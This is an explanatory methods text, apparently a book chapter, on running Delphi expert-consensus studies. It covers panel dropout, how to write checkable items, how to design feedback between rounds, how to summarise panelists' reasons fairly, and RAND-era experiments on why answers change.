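Overall dropout can be acceptable even when one group loses many of its members. *National priority setting partnership using a Delphi consensus process*, a British study on research into the care of newborn babies, lost 21.5% of its participants between the first and second rounds and 6.2% between the second and third. The loss was 13.7% among doctors and researchers, 47.5% among nurses and allied health professionals, and 53.9% among parents and former patients. If a panel began with 20 parents and 20 doctors and lost them at these rates, about 9 parents and 17 doctors would remain, and the parents' share of the panel would fall from half to about a third. The gap between patients and professionals is not always this large. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide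 to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, describes a study on oesophageal cancer surgery that lost 17% of its 185 patients and 15% of its 126 surgeons and nurses between rounds.

Losses also matter if the people who leave hold different opinions from those who stay, because the panel can appear to agree more than it did once dissenters leave. The convener can check for this by comparing the two groups' first-round answers.

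Conveners usually recruit more people than the last round needs, because some will drop out. If a fraction *a* of the panel leaves after each round, a study with *n* rounds has to start with the final number divided by (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹. To finish a three-round study with 60 people after losing 20% each time, the convener needs 60 ÷ 0.8², or 94. *Developing a consensus-based motivational care pathway for individuals with lower limb fractures*, a 2024 protocol, plans for at least 95 experts and a 25% loss between rounds, which would leave about 53 in a third round. Extra recruits keep the panel large enough, but they preserve its balance only if the convener recruits more heavily from the groups most likely to leave.

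### Keeping people on the panel

Of the nine people who missed the second round of *Beyond the canvas*, five cited lack of time, three gave personal reasons and one had lost interest. In *Determining the effectiveness of the Delphi method*, Yang (2013) interviewed eight staff members at the Centre for Workforce Intelligence, which planned the health and social care workforce in England. They blamed dropout on awkward survey software, questions that panelists misread or found too hard, doubts about the method, and the lack of a contract committing people to finish. Yang interviewed none of the panelists who had left, so these explanations come only from the organisers.

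Most of the remedies follow from such complaints. Khodyakov and colleagues advise conveners to ask fewer questions, test them on a few people beforehand, limit the number of rounds and explain from the start that the same questions will come back. They also suggest addressing panelists by name and making sure that emails arrive. *Protocol for developing an evidence-based expert consensus on efficacy evaluation*, for a 2026 study of tic disorders in children, specifies that panelists learn at the outset that each round takes 30 to 45 minutes, receive their invitation from someone they know, and get reminders on days 7 and 12 if they have not answered. The restraint study avoids holiday periods and allows three weeks for each reply.

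Delphi panelists are rarely paid. Khodyakov and colleagues cite a 2021 review in which only 8% of Delphi studies described any incentive. They recommend paying all panelists the same amount, to show that the researchers value everyone's expertise equally. If there is too little money to pay everyone, they suggest a prize draw among those who complete every round. Public acknowledgement or nomination by a professional society may also help, because people often regard being asked as an honour.

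It is hard to say which of these measures works best. *Beyond the canvas* kept nearly nine in ten of its panelists, but it used reminders, flexible deadlines and several other measures together and had no comparison group. Some conveners also let people return after missing a round. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a protocol for a study on pooling data from clinical trials, invites the whole panel to the second round, including people who did not answer the first. It plans to check whether counting only those who answered both rounds would change which items are chosen.

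## Writing the questions and running the first round

Once people have agreed to join a panel, the convener has to decide where the questions will come from. In an open first round, the convener asks one or more broad questions and turns the panelists' replies into items that everyone answers in the next round. Alternatively, the convener can draw up the items beforehand from published work and interviews, so that the panelists start rating or estimating in the first round.

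### Who supplies the issues

Even an open question needs some limits. *Resource papers in action research*, an online collection, recommends a question specific enough to keep out most irrelevant information but otherwise as open as possible. In *A ten-year Delphi forecast in the electronics industry*, panelists first described specific events they expected and later gave dates for them.

The main advantage of an open round is that panelists can add issues the convener has never heard of, which matters if readers will judge the study partly on its creativity. Suppose one expert in twenty would think of a certain issue. The chance that at least one of *n* experts mentions it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% for five people and 64% for twenty. But the convener has to run an extra round, and panelists have to write answers from scratch, which is harder than ticking boxes. They may also write mostly about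 their own specialty or recent news.

Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020), in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, describe how they prepared a list of statements about door-to-door air travel in Europe in 2035, including the journeys to and from the airports. They wanted to build scenarios, descriptions of possible futures that companies can use in planning. They reviewed recent research and interviewed 18 of the 55 experts they had approached, including people from airlines, airports and public transport. From this material they drafted 51 statements. They cut these to 17 after a workshop with two mobility researchers and written tests with two more.

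A list like this saves the panelists more time than it saves the convener. The interviews alone ran from March to October 2018, according to *Door to door travel in 2035* (Kluge and colleagues, 2020), which reports the forecast itself. The convener's contacts also influence the list. Thirteen of the 18 interviewees were in Germany, like all the authors, who acknowledge that this may have biased the answers because transport systems differ between countries. Of the 17 statements, six were about social trends and five about technology, but only one each about the environment and politics.

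More importantly, the questionnaire told panelists to assume no financial crises, natural catastrophes, medical crises or terrorist attacks. By September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, passenger demand for European carriers was more than 80% lower than a year earlier. Schmalz and colleagues conclude that a Delphi cannot capture some uncertainties, and point out that they had no information about the pandemic in 2018. But they had also told the panel to disregard medical crises, so an expert who thought one likely could not have shown it in the ratings. An open round with the same instruction would have missed the same risks.

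Interviews can come closer to an open round if the convener revises the list of statements between them. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, did this for a study of how the pandemic would affect European football. They interviewed 15 experts, three for each of five themes, and revised the statements after each interview. The experts then prioritised the statements on a short list, and the team kept 15. The team now thinks five to eight interviews would be enough for most forecasts. That would save a good deal of work, but it would reduce the chance of hearing an issue that one expert in twenty would raise from 54% to between 23% and 34%.

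A convener can also send out a prepared list with space for panelists to add missing issues. Panelists first answer the added items in the second round, so the study needs a third round if they are to reconsider those answers. Schmalz and colleagues considered treating their interviews as the first round, but only six of the 18 interviewees went on to answer the questionnaire.

### Turning free text into items

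If twenty panelists each make five suggestions, the convener has 100 to sort. The convener first splits any reply that contains several ideas and gives each idea a number that links it to the original text. The convener then groups ideas that mean the same thing and writes one item for each group. It helps if two people do the grouping separately and compare results, because they will notice different distinctions.

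Khodyakov and colleagues describe conveners who merge similar suggestions and then add those with enough support. This works against the purpose of an open question. If each expert has a one-in-twenty chance of raising an issue, a panel of twenty has a 64% chance of producing it, but if the convener requires three mentions, the chance of keeping it is only 8%. The number of mentions mainly indicates how easily an issue comes to mind, and the panel will judge its importance in the next round anyway. It seems safer to remove only duplicates and suggestions outside the study's scope, and to keep an unusual idea as a separate item, worded much as its author wrote it.

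Merging can lose ideas too. If one panelist suggests collecting luggage from people's homes and another suggests checking it in at railway stations, a merged item about "better luggage services" is too broad to find out what the panel thinks of either idea. The convener can send the panel the draft items with the original suggestions, so that people can object if their point is missing.

### Writing an item that can be checked

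All 17 statements about air travel are set in 2035. Nine contain the word "increasingly", and none gives a threshold or names a source for deciding whether it came true. Schmalz and colleagues write that nobody can get data to validate such research until the forecast date arrives, but these statements will be hard to check even then.

GESIS (2019), a German social science institute, advises survey writers to replace vague relative terms with exact ones, such as "recently" with "in the past four weeks" when asking whether someone has seen a doctor. An item should also make only one claim. One of the air travel statements predicted that airlines, public transport and airports would mainly provide transport, and that technology companies would take over extras such as shopping and entertainment. A panelist who agreed with only one of these predictions could not answer accurately.

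Vague wording can also make a panel appear to agree. Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the question formulation in Delphi-like surveys*, analysed 32,000 observations and found that abstract or lengthy questions drew less extreme and less varied answers. The data came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*. Less varied answers narrow the interquartile range, and conveners often read a narrow range as agreement. The questions presumably differed in subject as well as wording, so the wording may not explain the whole effect. Andersen (2023), in *Constructing Delphi statements for technology foresight*, reviewed the literature and found little research on how people understand the statements.

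One of the 17 statements predicted that public transport, airports, airlines and travel platforms would "increasingly collaborate to offer integrated mobility products and services". Panelists thought this very likely. Its probability rating and that of one related statement averaged 6.29 out of 7. Some such products already existed, as Kluge and colleagues note, so on one reading a single new partnership would be enough to make the statement true. A convener could rewrite it in four steps:

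1. Choose one event. "Collaborate" could mean shared data, joint timetables or a common ticket. Suppose the convener is most interested in airlines that sell a single ticket for a flight and a train journey to or from the airport.
2. Fix the date. "In 2035" could mean the first day of the year or the last, so the item says "on 31 December 2035".
3. Replace "increasingly" with a threshold. The convener lists the 20 largest European airlines in the questionnaire and asks whether at least 10 of them will sell the ticket.
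4. Name the source. The airlines' own websites on that date will settle the question. An airline that has closed counts as not selling the ticket.

The new item reads: "On 31 December 2035, at least 10 of the 20 airlines listed below sell, on their own websites, a single ticket for a flight and a train journey to or from the airport." It is in the present tense, which Schmalz and colleagues now think may suit such statements better than the future tense they used. Before choosing 10 as the threshold, the convener needs to count how many of the airlines already sell such a ticket, because the item is too easy if nine do. Panelists should see the count too, since some of them would otherwise have to guess it.

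The rewritten item covers much less than the original. For example, an airline that offered excellent connections by bus would not count. If the broad idea matters, the convener needs two or three precise items on different parts of it. A study that only explores possible futures can keep some broad statements, but its readers should not treat the ratings as checkable forecasts.

### Choosing the form of answer

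The same subject can lead to quite different questions, depending on the answer the convener wants.

| Form of answer | Example | Useful for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that at least 10 of the airlines will sell the ticket on 31 December 2035? | Forecasts of a single event | Many people find it hard to tell 60% from 70% |
| Year of occurrence | In what year will a tenth airline start selling the ticket? | Planning when to act | Some panelists will think it never happens |
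| Low, middle and high estimates | How many of the 20 airlines will sell the ticket? | Quantities, with the panelist's own uncertainty | The convener has to define "low" and "high" |
| Rating scale | How desirable is such a ticket, from 1 to 7? | Priorities, values and guideline items | Every item can receive a high rating |
| Ranking | Put these six improvements in order of value to passengers. | Choices under a limited budget | Ranks do not show how far apart the items are |

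When a question asks what year an event will happen, the convener has to offer "never" as an answer. If five panelists answer 2031, 2034, 2040, never and never, the median is still 2040, but the mean is undefined. The convener should also define the year, for example as the first year by which the panelist thinks the event is at least as likely as not to have happened. Even then, the share of panelists who name a year up to 2035 is not the probability that the event happens by 2035. If all five answer 2036, that share is zero, although each of them might think the event has a 45% chance of happening by 2035.

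Beiderbeck and colleagues used both forms in one study. They asked about short-term effects with a fixed date of 2022 and left the date open for longer-term changes, such as a salary cap for players. Mixing the two forms made the analysis much more complicated, and they now recommend using the same scale throughout for each kind of judgement.

The air travel panelists rated probability, impact and desirability on seven-point scales. That is reasonable for desirability, but a 6 for probability may mean 75% to one person and 90% to another. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that offering fewer points on a scale makes consensus more likely, simply because people have fewer ways to differ. Ranking forces panelists to choose, but the work grows quickly. Comparing every pair of *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 15 for six items and 136 for 17.

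Khodyakov and colleagues also advise against an "I do not know" option, because panelists are experts and can revise a first guess later. This advice is questionable when panelists know different things. In the road-charging example, the lawyer can only guess when the buses will arrive. It would be better to let the lawyer skip that question and to report how many panelists answered each one, an alternative Khodyakov and colleagues also mention.

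### Dalkey's trials of three estimates

Dalkey suspected that people who give a single number already have a rough range in mind. In two trials, he asked students for low, middle and high estimates of almanac figures. The true answer was meant to have a 25% chance of being below the low estimate, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 75% chance of being below the high one. These estimates are the quartiles of each student's own uncertainty, so the truth should fall between the low and high estimates about half the time. To Dalkey's surprise, the students had no difficulty giving them.

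In the first trial, a control group gave single estimates for the same 20 questions. The group that gave three estimates was more accurate on 10 questions in the first round, less accurate on 8 and equally accurate on 2. In the second round it was more accurate on 12 and less accurate on 8. This lead could easily be luck, since 20 coin tosses will produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Between the rounds, the three-estimate group improved on 14 questions and got worse on 5, while the control group improved on 7 and got worse on 1. The three-estimate group therefore had a larger net gain, nine questions against six, but a smaller share of its changes were improvements. Dalkey reported that neither the lead in accuracy nor the greater improvement was statistically significant by itself.

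The three-estimate group saw the means of its low, middle and high estimates as feedback, instead of the usual median and quartiles. Its members tended to guess too low, and its mean tended to be more accurate than its median. Dalkey could not tell how much of the improvement was due to this difference in feedback.

The second trial had 30 students, who saw the median and quartiles of the middle estimates. The group's median improved on 10 questions, got worse on 1 and stayed the same on 9. Dalkey judged this a much greater improvement than in any other experiment in the series, but the trial had no control group.

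He also combined the students' three estimates into one distribution for each question and took its peak as the group's answer. In the first trial, the peak was more accurate than the median of the middle estimates on 12 questions and less accurate on 8. In the second, it was more accurate on 7 and less accurate on 10, with three ties. Over both trials, the peak was more accurate on 19 questions and less accurate on 18, so the extra calculation did not help. But the standard deviation of the combined distributions was on average three times that of the single estimates. A convener who reports only how far single answers differ may therefore make the panel look much surer than its members are. Showing the members' uncertainty is a better reason to ask for three estimates than the doubtful gain in accuracy.

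### What to send with the questions

Many health panels read a summary of the evidence before the first round. Khodyakov and colleagues say this is especially helpful when patients and specialists sit on the same panel, because it gives them a common starting point. But everyone then relies on the same document, so if it leaves out an important trial, all the panelists may make the same error. A convener who also wants an open round should hold it before sending the summary, while panelists are still thinking independently. Beiderbeck and colleagues sent something shorter, two arguments for and two against each statement, to encourage panelists to consider both sides.

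The length of a questionnaire depends on the number of ratings as well as the number of items. The air travel panelists rated 17 statements on three scales, for a total of 51 ratings. The original 51 statements would have required 153 ratings. Some panelists still found the questionnaire too long, and one withdrew because of the time it took.

Extra questions might be worth the effort if they make people consider more factors, but Dalkey's evidence is mixed. In one trial, a group that answered two related questions alongside each main one improved on 9 of the 20 main questions between rounds and got worse on 5. A group without related questions improved on 6 and got worse on 3. In another trial, students improved on 4 of the 10 questions that came with related ones and got worse on 6, while on the 10 without them they improved on 5 and got worse on 3. Extra questions are easier to justify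 when the convener needs the answers for a calculation, as with birth and death rates in a population forecast.

A pilot test can show whether the questionnaire is too long or unclear. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend testing it several weeks ahead on people similar to the future panelists. The air travel team tested its questionnaire on mobility researchers, although most of its panelists worked in industry. This may be why the team underestimated how long answering would take. Because having testers complete the questionnaire is not enough to reveal ambiguity, the convener can also ask them what would have to happen for each statement to count as true. If two testers describe different events, the item needs rewriting.

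The first questionnaire should also ask for a rationale, or written reason, for each answer, because the convener will need these for the feedback. The air travel team made comments optional and still received 504 from 43 panelists, or about 30 per statement. The team found that number potentially overwhelming and sorted the comments into supporting and opposing arguments. Beiderbeck and colleagues reduced this sorting by giving panelists separate spaces for arguments on each side. If time is short, the convener can ask for reasons only on the most important items.

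Schmalz and colleagues emailed the questionnaire as a Word document, allowed at least two weeks for replies, and then sent reminders and telephoned people. When they found missing or double answers, they asked the panelists to correct them before calculating any results. They had to transfer the answers into a table and prepare a personal second questionnaire for each of more than 40 people, which was slow and prone to error. They would consider using an online form next time.

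## Designing the feedback between rounds

After the first round, the convener decides which answers and reasons to show the panelists before they answer again, whether to present them as figures or in words, and whether all panelists receive the same summary. People call the feedback "controlled" because the convener determines what it contains, as Drumm, Bradley and Moriarty (2021) explain in *'More of an art than a science'?*. Most conveners send statistics, comments that explain the panel's ratings, or both, according to MacFarlane and Zierhut (2025) in *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*.

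### Choosing what to show

Each form of feedback gives panelists some information and also puts some pressure on them.

| Feedback | What a panelist learns | Pressure or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median and quartiles | Where the middle of the panel lies, and how wide it is | A pull towards the median, without any reason to think it is right |
| Full distribution | Whether the answers form one cluster or several | People with isolated answers can see that nobody agrees with them |
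| The panelist's own earlier answer | How far it was from the others | A reminder may make people stick to it |
| Rationales from outlying panelists only | Why some people expect much more or much less | Dissenters do extra work, and nobody examines the majority's reasons |
| Rationales from everyone | What the whole panel is relying on | Much more to read |
| Counterarguments | Which reasons other panelists doubt, and why | People may drop a sound reason because others criticised it |
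| Results by type of expert | Whether, say, patients and doctors disagree | People may side with their own group or defer to a more prestigious one |

The median and quartiles are quick to prepare, but they can hide a split. Suppose nine panelists answer 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 19, 20, 20 and 21 years. The median is 7 and the quartiles are 5.5 and 20, if the convener leaves the median out of both halves. A panelist who sees only these figures cannot tell that nobody gave an answer between 7 and 19. Helmer reported that a few of RAND's panels gathered around two values. He thought that the two camps might be using different data, or interpreting the same data differently, and that several more rounds of anonymous debate might have uncovered the cause. If the convener shows all nine answers, panelists can see the gap, and the convener can then ask both camps what they based their answers on.

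Feeding back more detailed figures does not necessarily make answers more accurate. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tested feedback of individual percentiles, which show where an answer ranks within the group. Answers were no more accurate than with feedback of the median and quartiles.

Showing panelists their own earlier answers affects how often they change them. In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2018) randomly assigned experts to feedback that either included or left out their own first ratings. The experts who did not see their first ratings changed their opinions more often. They may have felt freer to reconsider, but some may have forgotten that they rated an item 6 and rated it 5 the second time, which would count as a change even though nothing had persuaded them. It therefore seems better to include the earlier answer, at least when the convener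 wants to interpret changes between rounds. This is laborious with paper questionnaires, as the air travel team found.

MacFarlane and Zierhut suggest that conveners sometimes analyse different types of expert separately. If the convener also shows the panel each group's results, patients can see, for example, that they rate a side effect as more serious than doctors do, which an overall median would hide. But small groups lose their anonymity. If a panel has two bus managers, either can work out the other's answer from their joint median, and if it has three, the median is one person's exact answer. The convener can combine such a group with a related one, or leave its figures out of the feedback.

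### Helmer's four questionnaires

Helmer's procedure, which produced the forecast about machines and IQ tests, introduces several of these kinds of feedback one after another. The second questionnaire gives the median and interquartile range, the third adds the reasons for extreme answers, and the fourth adds criticisms of those reasons. Only panelists whose answers fall outside the interquartile range have to give reasons.

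Outlying panelists are worth asking for their reasons, because someone who knows something the others don't will often give an unusual answer. A convener who has time to collect only a few reasons should start with them. But if "outlying" means outside the interquartile range, it covers about half of any panel, so in a 40-person study some 20 people have to justify their answers or change them. In Helmer's other account from the same year, *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967), the convener more gently invites these people to defend or re-evaluate their answers, but they still have to write the explanations.

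Panelists whose estimates fall in the middle never have to explain them, so the panel may never find out if most of them relied on the same outdated report. In Brown's version, all panelists give their reasons in the second round and name the factors they considered. They may also have to explain why they changed an answer. In the third round, they criticise one another's reasons and say which they find unconvincing. The convener summarises these objections for the fourth round and describes both the majority and the minority opinion.

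Brown's population forecast shows what a convener can learn from panelists' reasons. Panelists with low estimates expected birth control to become more common and more effective, while some with high estimates thought that too few people would accept it. A convener who notices that both sides are disagreeing about the same factor can ask in the next round what share of couples will use contraception in 2000, which specialists may be able to answer better than the original question. Other reasons had no direct counterargument. For example, some panelists with high estimates expected a world government to distribute food efficiently, which the others may not have considered.

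Panelists can also request information. In an experiment with ten graduate students, Dalkey added a round in which nobody made an estimate. Instead, each participant could ask the group two questions, and everyone saw the replies before estimating again. This gives panelists some control over the feedback, though they can only ask about things they know they are missing.

### Nine experts and a missing fact

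Suppose nine experts estimate how many months a city will need to get the cameras for its road charge working. They answer 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40. The median is 10. Excluding the median from both halves gives quartiles of 7 and 17.5 and an interquartile range of 10.5 months.

First, suppose the convener shows the panel only these figures. Listed in the same order, the experts now answer 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12, 12, 14 and 18. Five have moved towards the median. The four who had answered 8, 9, 10 and 12 have kept their answers because they saw that they were in the middle of the panel. The interquartile range has fallen to 5 months, from 8 to 13, but the median is still 10.

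Now suppose the expert who answered 20 had also explained that every camera site needs its own electricity connection, and that the grid operator took six months to provide these for the city's last project. Most of the panel had missed this. If the convener sends out this rationale with the figures, the experts answer 7, 8, 12, 13, 13, 12, 12, 14 and 18. Sorted, the answers are 7, 8, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 18, so the median is 12. The quartiles are 10 and 13.5, and the interquartile range is 3.5 months.

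Six of the nine experts give the same answer with the rationale as without it. The difference comes from the three who began with 8, 9 and 10. Their answers were well inside the range, so the figures gave them no reason to reconsider, but the fact about electricity did.

If the cameras in fact take 14 months, the figures alone leave the group's median answer four months too low, no better than before, while the rationale halves the error to two months. The figures do reduce the average error of the individual answers from 7.6 months to 4, but more than two-thirds of that reduction comes from one person, who changed their answer from 40 months to 18.

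The interquartile range at least halved with both kinds of feedback, so a convener who looked only at the range would have been pleased with either. If the cameras had taken only 10 months, the median would have been exactly right before the panelists read the rationale, and the rationale would have made it worse. That could have happened if the electricity connections had gone faster this time, or if the engineers had installed the cameras while waiting for them. Panelists can give a true fact too much weight, and they can also be persuaded by a false one. If the grid operator had really taken six weeks, the false figure of six months would have moved the same three people.

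### Experiments with figures and reasons

The nine experts are invented, but the 1970 experiment by Dalkey and colleagues had a similar result. Two groups answered 20 general information questions and could revise their answers after receiving feedback. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount and participants changed more of their answers. However, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could choose a fact that would help. The convener of a forecast has to rely on panelists for facts and cannot be sure which facts matter.

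Rowe and Wright made a more direct comparison in 1996. Some participants answered again without feedback, some saw means and medians, and some read other people's reasons but saw no averages. According to a summary in *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), accuracy improved most among those who read reasons, although they changed their answers less often. Their changes must therefore have improved accuracy more on average. A large number of revisions does not show that the feedback is working.

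Rationales don't free panelists from the influence of the majority, however. In *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (2005), Rowe, Wright and McColl compared a statistical summary, written rationales and repetition without feedback. Probability forecasts became more accurate over the rounds with either kind of feedback, but not with repetition alone. With both kinds, minorities moved towards the majority even when it was wrong. This is a reason to be careful with headcounts, because a convener who reports that seven panelists gave one argument and two gave another also shows readers which view is more popular.

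The three experiments support sending reasons or facts, but only the 1996 study suggests that reasons are better than figures, and it tested the two separately. Most conveners would want to send both, since a panelist who reads an argument for a longer delay also needs to know how long a delay the others expect. A convener can send the reasons first, let panelists revise, and then show the median. This adds a round, so it is worth considering mainly for a few important questions.

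### How much panelists can read

A panel of 20 can produce 20 rationales for every question. Belton, Wright and colleagues tested whether this much text overwhelms people in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*. They recruited 252 participants online and gave them ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Participants answered each question with a reason and a level of confidence. They then read 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 other answers with rationales, as if they belonged to a group of 7 to 19 people, and could revise their own answer.

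The researchers simulated the other group members using rationales collected beforehand from 30 different people, arranged so that two-thirds always contradicted the participant's answer. In half of the groups, everyone on the same side made the same argument in different words. In the other half, each side had three different arguments.

Participants rated their workload on a standard scale, and the median was 53 out of 100, about the same as for computer tasks in other studies. Ratings were not significantly higher in larger groups. In the groups of 19, participants who read varied arguments rated their workload about seven points higher than those who read repetitive ones.

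When the arguments were repetitive, participants in larger groups generally took longer. When the arguments were varied, the average time peaked at 58 minutes for groups of 13, then fell to 50 minutes for groups of 16 and 47 for groups of 19, even though they had more to read. Belton and colleagues suspect that participants in these larger groups switched to a simpler strategy, perhaps skimming or skipping some of the text. Reported interest and enjoyment also peaked in groups of 13, though most participants in every group rated both above the midpoint of the scale.

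Belton and colleagues found no evidence of overload in groups of up to 19. This is more reassuring about the number of rationales than the number of ideas, because even in the varied groups, participants saw at most six different arguments per question, several of them more than once. Nineteen real experts could easily produce more arguments, as well as longer and more technical ones. Participants also finished all ten questions without a break of several weeks between rounds, so the experiment could not show whether tired panelists would return for another round.

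Participants needed about 49 minutes on average across the groups, or five minutes per question. At that pace, the 17 statements about air travel would have taken nearly an hour and a half. A convener with a long questionnaire can limit the rationales to the questions where answers differ widely or that matter most to the decision. For the others, the median and quartiles may be enough. Combining repeated arguments also saves reading time without losing ideas. Belton and colleagues mention software that filters or organises rationales, but warn that it could still leave more than people can read carefully.

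### Summarising reasons fairly

In the camera example, three experts changed their minds because of a single rationale, which they read in the convener's words. Suppose the convener had written: "A few panelists worry about possible delays with the electricity supply." This is true, but it presents a fact as a feeling and leaves out the six months, so nobody can add them to an estimate. "A few" also makes the point seem minor. A convener who wanted a later date could have written: "Experienced engineers warn that the grid operator will hold up the scheme by at least six months." That wording makes the claim sound more authoritative and turns one past delay into a prediction. A fair version would be: "Every camera site needs its own electricity connection. The grid operator took six months to provide these for the city's last project."

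A convener can also slant the feedback by choosing which statistic to report. The mean of the nine first answers is 13.8 months because the one answer of 40 raises it. Reporting the mean instead of the median would be accurate, but it would give the panel a target nearly four months later. In the camera example, the mean happens to be closer to the truth, but the convener could not have known that. Experimenters have also moved panels by giving them invented statistics.

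Conveners rarely set out to deceive a panel, but they have opinions of their own and will find some reasons more sensible than others. A few rules make it harder for these opinions to affect the summary:

1. Fix the format before seeing the answers. If the plan is to report medians, the convener can't switch to means when the median looks inconvenient.
2. As with suggestions from an open round, merge only true duplicates. Two rationales are duplicates if they give the same reason for the same conclusion.
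3. Keep the figures, dates and examples that panelists gave, and state whether the argument supports a higher or a lower answer.
4. Write all the arguments in the same plain style and at similar length, and change the order from one question to the next. There is no need to have equal numbers on each side. If the panel found five good reasons for a delay and one against it, cutting four of the five would misrepresent the panel.
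5. Check factual claims where possible, and mark those that nobody could confirm. Dalkey thought that group estimation should include "active suppression of misinformation", and admitted that he did not know whether Delphi's feedback achieved it. The convener should correct an error openly, with a source, because silently deleting it would also hide why some panelists answered as they did.
6. Leave out job titles, headcounts and the author's level of confidence. As Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out, panelists may take confidence as a sign of status when it is not a valid sign of expertise.
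7. Ask a second person to compare the summary with the original rationales, preferably someone who expects a different result from the convener.

Panelists can also check the summary. Brown reports that in RAND's bombing experiment, the researchers interviewed the experts after the first questionnaire to go through their reasoning and after the third to clear up ambiguities. Interviewing everyone on a large panel takes too long, but the convener can send each panelist the edited version of their argument and ask whether it still makes their point. This is most useful for unusual arguments, which the convener is most likely to misunderstand and no other panelist will be able to correct.

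The convener should also keep the original rationales, with names removed, alongside the summaries sent to the panel. A reader who later wonders why the median rose from 10 to 12 months can then see what the panelists read before they changed their answers.

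## Understanding why answers change between rounds

When panelists change their answers after feedback, they may have learned something or merely given way to the majority. If the question is a forecast, the convener cannot tell which at the time. Dalkey's team at RAND could tell in 1968 because they asked students almanac questions, whose answers the researchers could look up.

### The 1968 results

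The students worked in groups of 11 to 30, and each group usually answered 20 questions, such as how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. They then saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers and tried again. The researchers checked whether the group's median had moved closer to the truth.

Eleven groups gave 220 medians to compare. Of these, 89 became more accurate, 80 stayed the same and 51 became less accurate, so 64% of those that changed improved. No group had more medians get worse than get better. Dalkey calculated that chance alone would produce an overall lead this large less than 1% of the time. The effect is probably real for these students, but it is modest.

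To test whether students improved simply by thinking twice, Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback. One group waited 24 hours, then improved on 9 of its 20 questions and got worse on 9. The other waited half an hour, improved on 4 and got worse on 7. A comparison group that saw the median and quartiles improved on 8 and got worse on 5. The two groups without feedback then received it before a third round. One of them improved on 9 questions and got worse on 5, but the other improved on 6 and got worse on 6, so Dalkey's statement that they showed "definite improvement" is true of only one group.

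In one experiment, sharing reasons did not improve accuracy either. Students whose second answers were outside the first-round interquartile range had to explain them, and the whole group read a summary of the explanations before the third round. Between the second and third rounds, this group improved on 4 questions and got worse on 8. A group that saw only medians and quartiles improved on 4 and got worse on 1. None of these changes was statistically significant.

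Rowe and Wright later found the opposite, with people who read reasons improving the most. The RAND students may have had few good reasons to offer, since they were mostly guessing. Dalkey thought that "piling opinion on opinion" might soon stop helping, but that hard information might keep helping. RAND's 1970 experiment with added facts supported this.

### Who changes, and by how much

The distance between a student's answer and the median best predicted whether the student would change that answer. Dalkey measured this distance in units of the gap between the median and the quartile on the student's side. The chance of a change rose almost linearly up to about two units and became erratic beyond that. More students moved exactly to the nearest quartile than a general drift towards the median would explain, so some probably treated the quartile as a target.

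Mulgrave and Ducanis (1975) found much the same in a study of 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. In the second round, more than half of those whose answers were outside the interquartile range changed them, compared with fewer than a third of those inside it. This was true of every type of question they asked.

The true answer had an effect too, though a much smaller one. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer moved more. Dalkey compared this to two physical forces, a strong "pull of the median" and a weak pull of the truth. The students could not see the true answer, so its pull must have come from what they already knew. For example, if the median is 9,000, a student with a good reason to answer 5,000 may keep that answer, while one who picked it at random has no reason to.

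Because the pull of the median was so much stronger, the spread of answers shrank more than the error. In the first round, the average error of a group's median was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the answers, so close agreement was a sign of accuracy. In the second round, the error was larger for the same spread. Suppose that a standard deviation of 4 goes with an error of 2 in the first round. If feedback then cuts the standard deviation to 2, the error might fall only to 1.8, rather than to 1 as the first-round ratio would suggest. Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much.

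Feedback also tended to reduce accuracy when the first median was already very accurate, because most possible changes would move it away from the truth. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round for such questions if the convener could identify them. The convener could reasonably do this by looking for questions with both a narrow first-round spread and a high average self-rating.

### A model of holdouts and swingers

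If everyone moves towards the median and nobody crosses it, the median stays where it is. It did not change when the nine experts in the camera example saw only figures. The mean can move more easily, but only if some people change their answers more than others do.

Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answers, and "swingers", who changed them. Let *h* be the share of holdouts and *H* the mean of their answers, and let *S* be the mean of the swingers' first answers. The mean of the whole group is then

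G = hH + (1 − h)S

Suppose that after feedback each swinger moves a fraction *k* of the way to *G*. The swingers' new mean is S + k(G − S). Since G − S equals h(H − S), this is the same as S + kh(H − S). The holdouts have not moved, and the swingers make up a share 1 − *h* of the group, so the group mean changes by

k · h(1 − h)(H − S)

The mean therefore moves towards the holdouts. The shift is largest when half the group holds out and zero when everyone or nobody does.

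Suppose 40% of a panel keep their answers, which have a mean of 10. The other 60%, the swingers, start with a mean of 20, and each moves halfway to the group mean. The group mean starts at 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. The swingers' mean then falls from 20 to 18, and the group mean falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2, to 14.8. Whether this makes the group mean more accurate depends on the true value.

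| True answer | Holdouts' error | Group's error before feedback | Group's error after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 12 | 6 | 7.2 |

In this example, the group improves if the true value is below 15.4, halfway between the old mean and the new one. More generally, the true value has to be on the holdouts' side of the group mean. Over many questions, a group that gains no new information will benefit from feedback only if the people who keep their answers tend to know more than those who change them.

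The spread narrows whether the truth is 8 or 22, so the panel would look equally successful to a convener in both cases. If the swingers' first answers ran from 14 to 26, their second answers run from 15 to 21, which halves the width of their range but moves the group mean by only 1.2.

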